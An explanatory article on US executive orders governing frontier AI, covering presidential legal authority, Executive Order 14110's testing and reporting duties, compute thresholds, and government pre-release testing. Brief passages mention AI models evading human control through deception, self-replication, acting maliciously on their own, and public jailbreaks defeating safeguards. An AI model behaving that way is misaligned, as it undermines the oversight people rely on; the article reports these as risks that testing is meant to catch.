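# National executive directives on frontier AI: safety testing, security standards and labour-market reviews

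## What an executive order can and cannot compel

An executive directive is any instrument that a government issues without a new act of its legislature, such as a presidential order, a ministerial decision, a cabinet plan or an agency rule. Since 2023 governments have used directives to arrange safety tests and set security standards for frontier models (general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day), and to commission studies of AI's effect on jobs. A directive can take effect within days, while a bill may spend years in a legislature and then fail. But many directives bind only the government's own staff, officials carry some of them out late or never, and a new government can usually cancel them.

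In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, national directives on AI usually take the form of executive orders, which are written instructions from the President to federal agencies. Their authority comes from the Constitution or from powers that Congress has delegated. No statute defines the term "executive order" or gives the President a general power to issue one, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. Presidents have nonetheless issued them since George Washington asked the heads of his departments for an account of their affairs. A presidential memorandum or proclamation can have the same legal force if it rests on a real source of presidential power.

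An executive order instructs officials in the President's chain of command. According to the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order*, the President addresses it to them in the first person, usually after an opening formula about "the authority vested in me". Those officials must obey if the instruction is lawful. An order alone imposes no duties on a private company, which is outside the chain of command. To impose one, the President needs a power over companies that Congress has given the executive, and most legal disputes about executive orders concern whether Congress did so.

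### Truman's steel mills and an imagined AI order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened to halt production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes.

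Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories by what Congress had done about the subject. Suppose a President signs an order whose only operative line is "no frontier model may be released without federal approval".

If Congress has authorised the action, the President holds his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and courts give the order what Jackson called "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation". The imagined order would fall into this category if a statute had created a licensing office for AI models. The case is harder if the President has no such statute and relies on an older, broadly worded one, since courts then ask how much power Congress meant to delegate. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry to the country because the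 immigration statute let the President decide whom to exclude, for how long and on what conditions. Richards notes that an order on purely domestic matters may get less deference.

Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. Long practice strengthens a President's claim in this zone. In 1915 the Supreme Court let a President withdraw public land from private claims without a specific statute, partly because at least 252 earlier orders had reserved land similarly and Congress had never objected. Presidents have no such history of licensing the release of software to Americans, so they would have to rely on their constitutional role as commander in chief or on their lead in foreign affairs. Those powers might support an order about the military's own models, but they are a weak basis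 for regulating a chatbot sold to the American public.

The President's authority is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Had Congress debated a licensing scheme and rejected it, or set up a different system of oversight, the imagined order would stand only if the Constitution gave the President exclusive power over the subject. He has such power over very few subjects, one of which is recognising foreign states, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. The power to regulate commerce belongs to Congress, so the courts would probably strike the order down, as they did Truman's.

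The Supreme Court has since described the categories as points along a spectrum. Without a new statute, the imagined order would fall toward the weak end, and even people who want federal approval of AI models think so. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, defend approval before release as sound policy but conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation to empower an agency. Their main reason is the major questions doctrine, the courts' rule that an official who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay hostile to the administration's methods, also concludes that courts would immediately block a permit scheme that lacked a plausible statutory basis.

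A statute could also be challenged, because some limits bind Congress as well as the President. In the 1990s a researcher, Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a government licence for an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that software was a form of speech, but the litigation left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They expect courts to accept an approval scheme if it gives developers proper procedures for challenging a refusal.

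### Five routes from an order to a company

Presidents can rarely command companies outright, so they direct agencies to use powers the agencies already hold. A company that refuses to comply risks much more under some of these powers than under others.

An executive order can require companies to give the government information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence. The Act also lets the President give some contracts priority and allocate materials, and President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act's power to demand information. A company that refuses to provide it can face a subpoena, and wilful refusal is a crime that carries a fine or up to a year in prison. But this power covers only reporting, so a developer that has filed its test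 results can still release the model.

Export control laws give the executive stronger powers of compulsion. Under these laws it can require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and a company that goes ahead without one risks civil penalties and criminal prosecution. The laws govern only dealings with foreigners, but this limit matters less for a developer whose product is available worldwide over the internet.

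The government is also a customer, and an order can require agencies to include certain terms in their contracts. A company that rejects those terms loses the sale, but it pays no fine and can still sell to everyone else. Procurement therefore puts more pressure on a shipbuilder whose only buyer is the government than on an AI developer with millions of private subscribers, though a large developer may still want the government's business for its prestige.

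Agency rulemaking binds companies most broadly. An order can instruct an agency to propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version, which then has the force of law. Companies that break the rule face the penalties Congress set in the underlying statute. Companies can also sue, and a court will strike the rule down if the agency went beyond that statute. An order therefore cannot give an agency regulatory power that Congress has not granted. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

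The last route is the voluntary agreement, which needs no statute and which a company can decline without breaking the law. A Just Security essay argues that leading AI firms that sign gain a say in the rules, an official status that smaller rivals lack, and protection for their market position. The government can also pressure companies to sign. The essay draws a comparison with the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities favourable access to federal funds in return for accepting new conditions. The compact was formally voluntary, but the government controlled grants and visas on which the universities depended. A company's freedom to refuse a voluntary AI scheme similarly depends on what else the government could do to it.

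### How far contract terms can go

Courts have tested procurement more than any other route. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President prescribe policies that he "considers necessary" to carry out the Act, whose stated purpose is an economical and efficient system of federal purchasing. Presidents of both parties have interpreted this power broadly.

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to include a clause in new contracts requiring contractors to follow workplace safety guidance, which required vaccination against Covid-19. The requirement covered employees who worked on a federal contract and those who shared a workplace with them. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), seven states and a builders' association won a preliminary ruling against the mandate in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Grant, who wrote the lead opinion,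 read the Procurement Act as a power to direct officials in using authority they already have. On her reading, the President cannot tell a purchasing officer to require vaccination unless a provision of the Act lets the officer require it. A majority of the three judges did not adopt this reading, which weakens it as precedent.

The Fifth Circuit and, in January 2023, the Sixth Circuit also ruled against the mandate. The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine to the President himself, according to the ABA Journal's *'Major questions' doctrine applies to presidential authority, 5th Circuit says*.

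Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the same Act lets a President raise the minimum wage for federal contractors. Biden raised it to $15 an hour, and in November 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the Act gave him no authority to do so. Nagel, Taylor and colleagues (2024), lawyers who advise contractors, noted that this ruling conflicted with those of other circuits. In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage increase. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Delivers Boost to Presidential Authority Under the FPASA*, the order met the court's two-part test: the President had judged that the higher wage would benefit government contracting, and the order was compatible with the statute's wording.

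A third dispute concerns project labour agreements, in which contractors and unions settle working terms before a construction job begins. Biden's order of February 2022 made them the default on federal projects worth $35 million or more. Two builders' associations sued, arguing among other things that the requirement broke a statute guaranteeing open competition for contracts. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against them in *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026). The order allowed officials to grant an exception whenever an agreement would reduce the number of bidders too much or conflict with a statute. The court reasoned that the order could not conflict with the competition statute so long as officials took the exceptions seriously, because the order had incorporated that statute by reference. In June 2026 the associations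 asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026).

These rulings are not fully consistent, but contract terms tend to be safer from legal challenge the closer they stay to the work the government is paying for. A clause requiring any AI model sold to an agency to pass a security test first therefore looks fairly safe. A clause forbidding a contractor to release any model without federal approval looks much more like the vaccine mandate, since it uses the contract to govern the rest of the company's business.

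### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

A President might declare a national emergency to support the imagined order. The main statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It requires the President to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States and declare a national emergency. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit a long list of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The statute lets him do this through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", which could appear to support a licensing scheme for AI models.

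In 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. No earlier President had read IEEPA to authorise tariffs in the half century since it was enacted.

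The six justices agreed on the result and on that reading of the text, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to "regulate" imports. IEEPA still plainly permits blocking property and prohibiting transactions with foreigners, as Presidents have done for decades, so the ruling is not a general defeat for emergency powers.

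The foreign element is the obstacle for the imagined AI order. The sanctions law's text would fit an order that stopped a developer from selling a model to customers in a hostile state. It would be harder to apply to an order that stopped an American company from releasing its own model to Americans, because the threat would come largely from inside the country and it is not obvious what foreign interest there would be in the property. The government could reply that anything released on the internet reaches foreigners within the hour. No court had to consider that argument in the tariff case, *Learning Resources*, but after that decision a President making it could expect judges to ask why Congress would have used a sanctions law to authorise a licensing system for a major industry without saying so clearly.

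A president who can no longer rely on one statute may also be able to continue a policy under another. The administration introduced replacement tariffs within hours under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days, so the President could no longer set the tariff at any level for as long as he liked.

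### The closing clauses, and who can sue

Nearly every modern order ends with standard provisions directing agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and as far as their budgets allow. These provisions also state that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States.

The "applicable law" clause requires officials to follow the statute wherever the order conflicts with one. It also helps the government's lawyers defend the order, for much the same reason that the exceptions saved the labour-agreement order. A plaintiff who challenges an order on its face, before officials have applied it, must show that they could not apply it lawfully in any circumstances, which is hard to do when the order exempts every unlawful application. But in 2018 the Ninth Circuit struck down Trump's order withholding federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, those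 that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The judges refused to let a general promise to follow the law override what the order plainly told agencies to do. They also rejected a narrower interpretation that the Attorney General had written after the lawsuits began, as Richards recounts.

The clause on enforceable rights protects the government from the opposite complaint, that it failed to act. Suppose an order directs an agency to publish a testing standard within 180 days, and the agency never does. A safety group that wanted the standard cannot sue for it on the basis of the order. The President can dismiss the officials responsible or overlook the missed deadline, but outsiders have little recourse.

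People who want to stop an order also face obstacles. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, under which most challenges to federal agencies proceed, does not cover the President, so challengers usually sue the officials who carry out the order. They also need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Importers could show customs bills, and the builders' associations could name projects on which their members would have bid. An order for an agency to study AI and employment injures nobody in this sense, and neither does an invitation to share a model voluntarily. Much of what Presidents have ordered on AI is of this kind, so courts may never rule on it.

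A successful legal challenge may also protect only the parties who brought it. The trial judge in the Georgia case had blocked the vaccine mandate nationwide, but the Eleventh Circuit limited the protection to the parties who had sued. The Sixth Circuit likewise limited protection to Kentucky, Tennessee, Ohio and two Ohio sheriffs' offices, as the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit bans enforcement of Biden’s vaccine mandate for federal contractors* reported. A company that stays out of the litigation may still have to comply.

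### How orders, rules and statutes end

Executive orders stay in force after a President leaves office, until a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them or a President withdraws them. A President can withdraw an order with one signature, without holding a hearing, waiting or giving reasons. Richards traces a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush requiring federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Five Presidents similarly changed the policy on project labour agreements between 1992 and 2022.

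An executive order can survive a change of party. Trump revoked Biden's $15 wage soon after returning to office, but his budget director told agencies in June 2025 that Biden's order on labour agreements was still in effect. Trump's lawyers then defended that order in court. In a brief quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Eleventh Cir. to Weigh Trump Defense of Biden Project Labor Rule*, they claimed that the President has "broad and flexible authority" under the Procurement Act. A President may have good reason to protect a power even when he dislikes how his predecessor used it.

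Emergency measures can last for decades. The first emergency under IEEPA, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in effect. Congress can end an emergency over a President's objection only with enough votes to override a veto.

Final rules are harder to undo than orders. Biden signed the labour-agreement order in February 2022, and the agencies issued their final rule in December 2023, after public comment. Revoking the order would not have erased the rule. The agencies would have had to propose a repeal, take comments again, explain why they had changed their position, and defend that explanation in court if someone sued. A President can act faster, for example by telling officials to grant exceptions freely, but the rule stays on the books and a later President can go back to enforcing it.

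Only Congress can repeal a statute, and that takes both chambers and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto. Congress can change or revoke an executive order by the same process, but seldom does. One study that Richards cites found that it had modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders. More often it refuses to fund an order's implementation. Occasionally it writes an order's terms into law, as it did with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia. A President who wants to lift those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute.

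## 2023 and 2024: the first United States order on safety testing and model security

No federal statute governed frontier models in 2023, so the White House began with a voluntary agreement. On 21 July it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments on safety, security and trust. The central commitment was red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the companies agreed to do this both internally and externally, and to cover misuse, societal risks and national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) records that they also agreed to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, and to treat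 model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as core intellectual property. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove the developer's safeguards.

The commitments created no legal duties. JD Supra (2023) noted that they applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry's current best, which left out every product already on sale. Each company chose its own tests and decided what result was good enough. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. A signatory that broke its commitments risked embarrassment and perhaps a case from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the commitments but wrote that they "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration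 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Three months later, an executive order made part of this compulsory. Developers would have to tell the government what safety and security measures they were taking, but they could still choose the measures.

### Section 4 of the 2023 order, clause by clause

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered civil rights, privacy, skilled immigration and many other subjects, and it commissioned studies of AI's effect on jobs. The testing and security provisions in section 4 depend on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in section 3. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a model that was trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security,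 the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and adding safeguards did not exempt it. A chatbot that refused to explain how to culture a pathogen still counted if it could explain once someone removed the refusals. This was sensible, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

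Section 4.1 gave most of its tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. Within 270 days, NIST had to produce guidelines for red-teaming and two supplements, one on generative AI for its existing framework for managing AI risks and one on secure software development. The Energy Department had the same deadline for a plan to build tools for testing whether models produced nuclear, biological or chemical threats. None of this bound developers, because NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

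Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. Under clause (A), companies had to report current and planned training, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. Clause (B) covered who owned and possessed the model weights and what physical and cyber protections the weights had. Clause (C) covered red-team results and the measures the company had taken in response.

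Clause (C) tied those results to guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: how much the model helped non-state actors make biological weapons, whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, whether it could use tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could replicate itself or spread.

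The order required companies to provide information about their safety tests and the protections for their model weights, but set no minimum standard for either. A company that had run no test on self-replication could truthfully report that it had no results. A developer with alarming test results and weak server security would have complied by describing both accurately, and could still have released the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) at one point describes the order more broadly than its wording supports, as requiring companies to red-team their models and secure the weights.

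Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The requirement applied even to cloud companies and other owners that did not train models themselves.

A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud services. Biden based it on IEEPA, an emergency powers statute that requires a foreign threat, which was easy to identify in this case. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have to verify their customers' identities. The Department published a proposal in January 2024 but did not finalize the rules while Biden was in office.

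Section 4.3 covered users of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Agencies had to assess the risks every year, and the Department of Homeland Security had to write safety guidelines for operators. Officials then had to start work on making those guidelines mandatory, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". This was potentially the section's most forceful instruction, but it depended on the powers each agency already had over its industry. The order's definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which it only encouraged to take part.

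### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Predicting whether a model will perform well at dangerous tasks is hard, so the order needed a simpler test of who had to report. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Department did so, the order applied a training-compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

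The reporting threshold for computing clusters was based on speed. Owners had to report a cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, if the cluster's theoretical maximum capacity reached 10^20 operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second. If a company installs 100,000 chips rated at 10^15, the cluster has a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The company must report the cluster even if half the chips sit idle, because only the theoretical maximum counts. In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it was running a cluster of about this size in Memphis.

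A training run never reaches the theoretical maximum, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the company crosses the training threshold of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A model trained on biological sequences would cross its lower threshold on the same cluster in about 42 minutes.

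The time the imagined cluster would need to reach 10^26 operations depends a good deal on utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, also calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. The developers cautiously assumed 30 per cent utilisation but measured 85 per cent in one stage of training and 56 per cent in another. The cluster would need almost 39 days at 30 per cent and less than 14 days at 85 per cent.

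The order also did not specify the numerical precision at which to rate a chip. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an owner who used the higher figure would reach the cluster threshold with about 50,000 chips. Heim and Koessler doubt that such discrepancies matter much for training totals, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error changes when developers cross the training threshold by about six months.

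As late as February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). As far as outsiders could tell, the general threshold applied to plans and training runs while the order was in force, but not to any finished model.

### What a compute threshold misses

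The best argument for counting operations is that officials can do it before there is a model to test, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that the count is cheap, that a cloud provider could check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it spares small companies because only rich ones can afford so much compute. They also think a compute threshold is hard to evade because, for a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous.

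But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as an even less direct one. A very large model might not be dangerous, while a small one trained on the right biological data might be. The order's lower threshold for biological models addressed the second case, but the order had no equivalent for small models specialised in hacking.

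A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year to reach the same capability. Developers also refine models after the main training run with further examples and feedback, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, could then perform like one that had reached it. They nevertheless recommended counting only the main run, because refinement usually added about 1 per cent to the total and many companies would refine the same model repeatedly. That reasoning suited the models of early 2024 better than later ones, because developers began to spend far more compute on reinforcement learning.

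The order also did not count the compute a model uses to answer a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better on hard problems when it had longer to reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons at length. The European Union's AI Act, whose threshold is 10^25 training operations, also leaves this compute out.

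The government had no independent way to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the American order nor any other regime it examined had a technical mechanism for confirming that a developer had counted correctly or disclosed every training run. Cloud providers could in principle have supplied the check that Heim and Koessler describe, but the order did not require this for American customers.

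How serious these faults are depends on what a developer must do after crossing the compute threshold. Under the 2023 order it had to write a report, so if the model proved harmless, the only harm was some unnecessary paperwork. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in that role, as an initial filter that helps officials decide where to look, but they do not think compute alone should decide which precautions a developer must take. The same threshold would be much harder to defend as the test for whether a company may release a model. Missing a dangerous model altogether is a worse failure for a filter than flagging a harmless one. The order partly addressed this by letting the Commerce Department revise the thresholds without going back to Congress.

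### Section 705 and the charge that Biden stretched it

The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole as authority for the reporting duty, but the relevant power is in section 705. That section lets the President obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but the possible prison term is a more serious penalty. The law keeps the information confidential in most cases.

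Conservative critics objected that Biden had turned a law about industrial supply into a law about AI safety. They read section 705 as a way to gather information in support of the Act's powers to give contracts priority and pay companies to expand production. Officials could use it to find out, for example, how many factories make a certain kind of steel. The critics argued that Biden wanted to know whether AI models were dangerous, when he was neither placing priority orders for them nor subsidising them, and Congress had passed no law giving the executive the job of assessing their dangers.

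Defenders could cite both the Act's text and past practice. Section 705 does not require an emergency or a shortage, and the Commerce Department had used it for decades to run compulsory surveys of industries that matter to defence. The Act also defines "national defense" broadly, and Congress later amended the definition to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order follows this wording closely, giving the purpose of the reports as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and infrastructure. If the armed forces and power companies will depend on a model, the government has a defence reason to ask whether it works and whether a foreign state could steal it.

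The defence is stronger for some of the questions than for others. The location of computing clusters and the protection of weights are ordinary subjects for a survey of industrial capacity. Whether a model can copy itself is further from what Congress had in mind in 1950, and a permanent reporting system looks more like regulation than a single survey does. But a duty to answer questions is much lighter than a tariff or a licence, so a court would have had less reason to suspect that the President was claiming an extraordinary power. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before any court had ruled on the point.

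As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act was still in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date had been 30 September until a stopgap spending law extended it (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed that law by 370 votes to 48, and it took effect on 2 September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that never expire. Section 705, the power behind Biden's reporting duty, is not among them, so it would also lapse on 11 December without a renewal.

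Congress has renewed provisions of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it let the law lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. If the reporting duty had still been in force at the second lapse, the Commerce Department would have lost the power to enforce it for several weeks. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000.

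In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million under the Defense Production Act for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The funding uses the Act's power to support production, which is separate from section 705.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department met its 90-day deadline almost to the day. In late January 2024 the White House announced that the Department had used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to report information, including their safety test results. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, carried out this first survey. The public never saw the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned.

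On 9 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule that would have made the reports routine. Companies would have notified it every quarter if they had trained, or planned within six months to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if they had or planned a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the Bureau. The proposal also raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

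If the proposal had become a final rule, the duty would not have lapsed when a President revoked the order. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the Bureau issued no final rule before Biden left office.

### NIST's guidance and a new institute

NIST published its main documents on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. A profile for generative AI described 12 kinds of risk, from dangerous information about weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggested more than 200 actions to manage them. A companion guide to secure software development advised developers to protect training data and model weights as well as code. Both documents were final versions, but following them was voluntary.

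A third document, on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, was only a draft. It advised developers to predict a model's capabilities before training it, to plan how to protect its weights, and to release it only once they had reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level. A second draft appeared in January 2025, days before the change of administration. NIST had not finished this guidance, its most relevant to frontier models, when the order that commissioned it ended.

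The misuse draft came from the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside NIST. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the Institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while governments were gathering for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. Congress had passed no law to create it, and it had no power to demand a model from anyone. (In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

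The Institute filled a gap in the reporting scheme, because a company's report contains only what the company looked for and chose to write down. Government testers who can use a model themselves may find things the company missed. Section 4.2 did not require companies to give this access before release, so the Institute had to negotiate for it.

### The first government tests

On 29 August 2024 the Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on research into risks and ways of reducing them. The Institute planned to give the companies feedback together with the UK AI Safety Institute, which already had experience of such tests. Both companies had promised external testing when they signed the July 2023 commitments. The agreements gave them a government partner for that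 testing but did not let the government stop a release.

Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model the two institutes tested jointly. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later.

The results on dangerous capabilities were not alarming by the standards of the time. On cybersecurity tasks that the British testers rated at apprentice level, the model succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the best of the other models they tested. The American testers used a different set of hacking challenges and found the model slightly behind the best comparison model. However, its safeguards failed in most cases when the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways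 of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its restrictions.

In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1. The American testers gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a flaw to recover hidden text. It solved 45 per cent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. It also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved.

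These tests were short and preliminary, and a low score can mean that the testers had too little time to get the best out of a model. Comparing models can show that a new one is slightly better than its rivals, but not whether any of them is dangerous. Neither report included a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. Unlike the compulsory reports, however, the agreements had produced published results from tests that government staff ran themselves.

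### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the national security memorandum on AI that section 4.8 of the 2023 order had called for. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The Institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, if developers cooperated. The tests were to examine whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities.

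Answering some of these questions requires classified information. A tester cannot judge whether a model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, for example, without knowing how such weapons work. The memorandum therefore directed the Energy Department to develop classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks and the National Security Agency to do the same for cyber threats. In November the Institute set up a task force to coordinate its work with those two agencies and other departments.

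The memorandum also treated the theft of American AI as a problem for the intelligence agencies, directing them to identify foreign threats to developers and help the companies protect themselves. Section 4.2 had called for companies to describe how they guarded their model weights, and the memorandum offered some of them help in guarding those weights better. Neither set a security standard.

All these instructions went to officials, and developers could still decline. The Institute had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, which was three months into the next administration.

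## 2025: the repeal of that order and what replaced it

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies had spent almost fifteen months carrying it out, and its last deadlines were still three months away. How much the repeal undid depends partly on how much the agencies had finished, and the White House reported more progress than outside checks found.

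### How much of the 2023 order agencies had carried out

In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the order's first year, "more than one hundred in all" (Axios, 2024). Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), who had been checking such claims, divided the order into 150 requirements. They counted a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheets, such as a published report or an agency's announcement. They marked it "in progress" if an agency had done part of it or the evidence was ambiguous.

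The figures below for the first 90 days come from Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), and those for the first 180 days come from Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*. The second row includes the tasks in the first.

| Tasks due within | White House reported complete | Stanford verified complete | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
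| 90 days | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 | 11 | 9 |

Across all 150 requirements, including those not yet due, Stanford counted 54 as implemented at 180 days and 25 as in progress.

A task that could not be verified may still have been done. The Commerce Department did not disclose what it asked developers about their models under section 4.2, or what they answered, so Stanford HAI marked that duty only as in progress. Secrecy is easy to defend in that case, but harder to defend for the Transportation Department's working group on AI, for which the researchers found no specific evidence outside the fact sheet. Their line-by-line tracker, last updated in June 2024, does not cover the order's final seven months.

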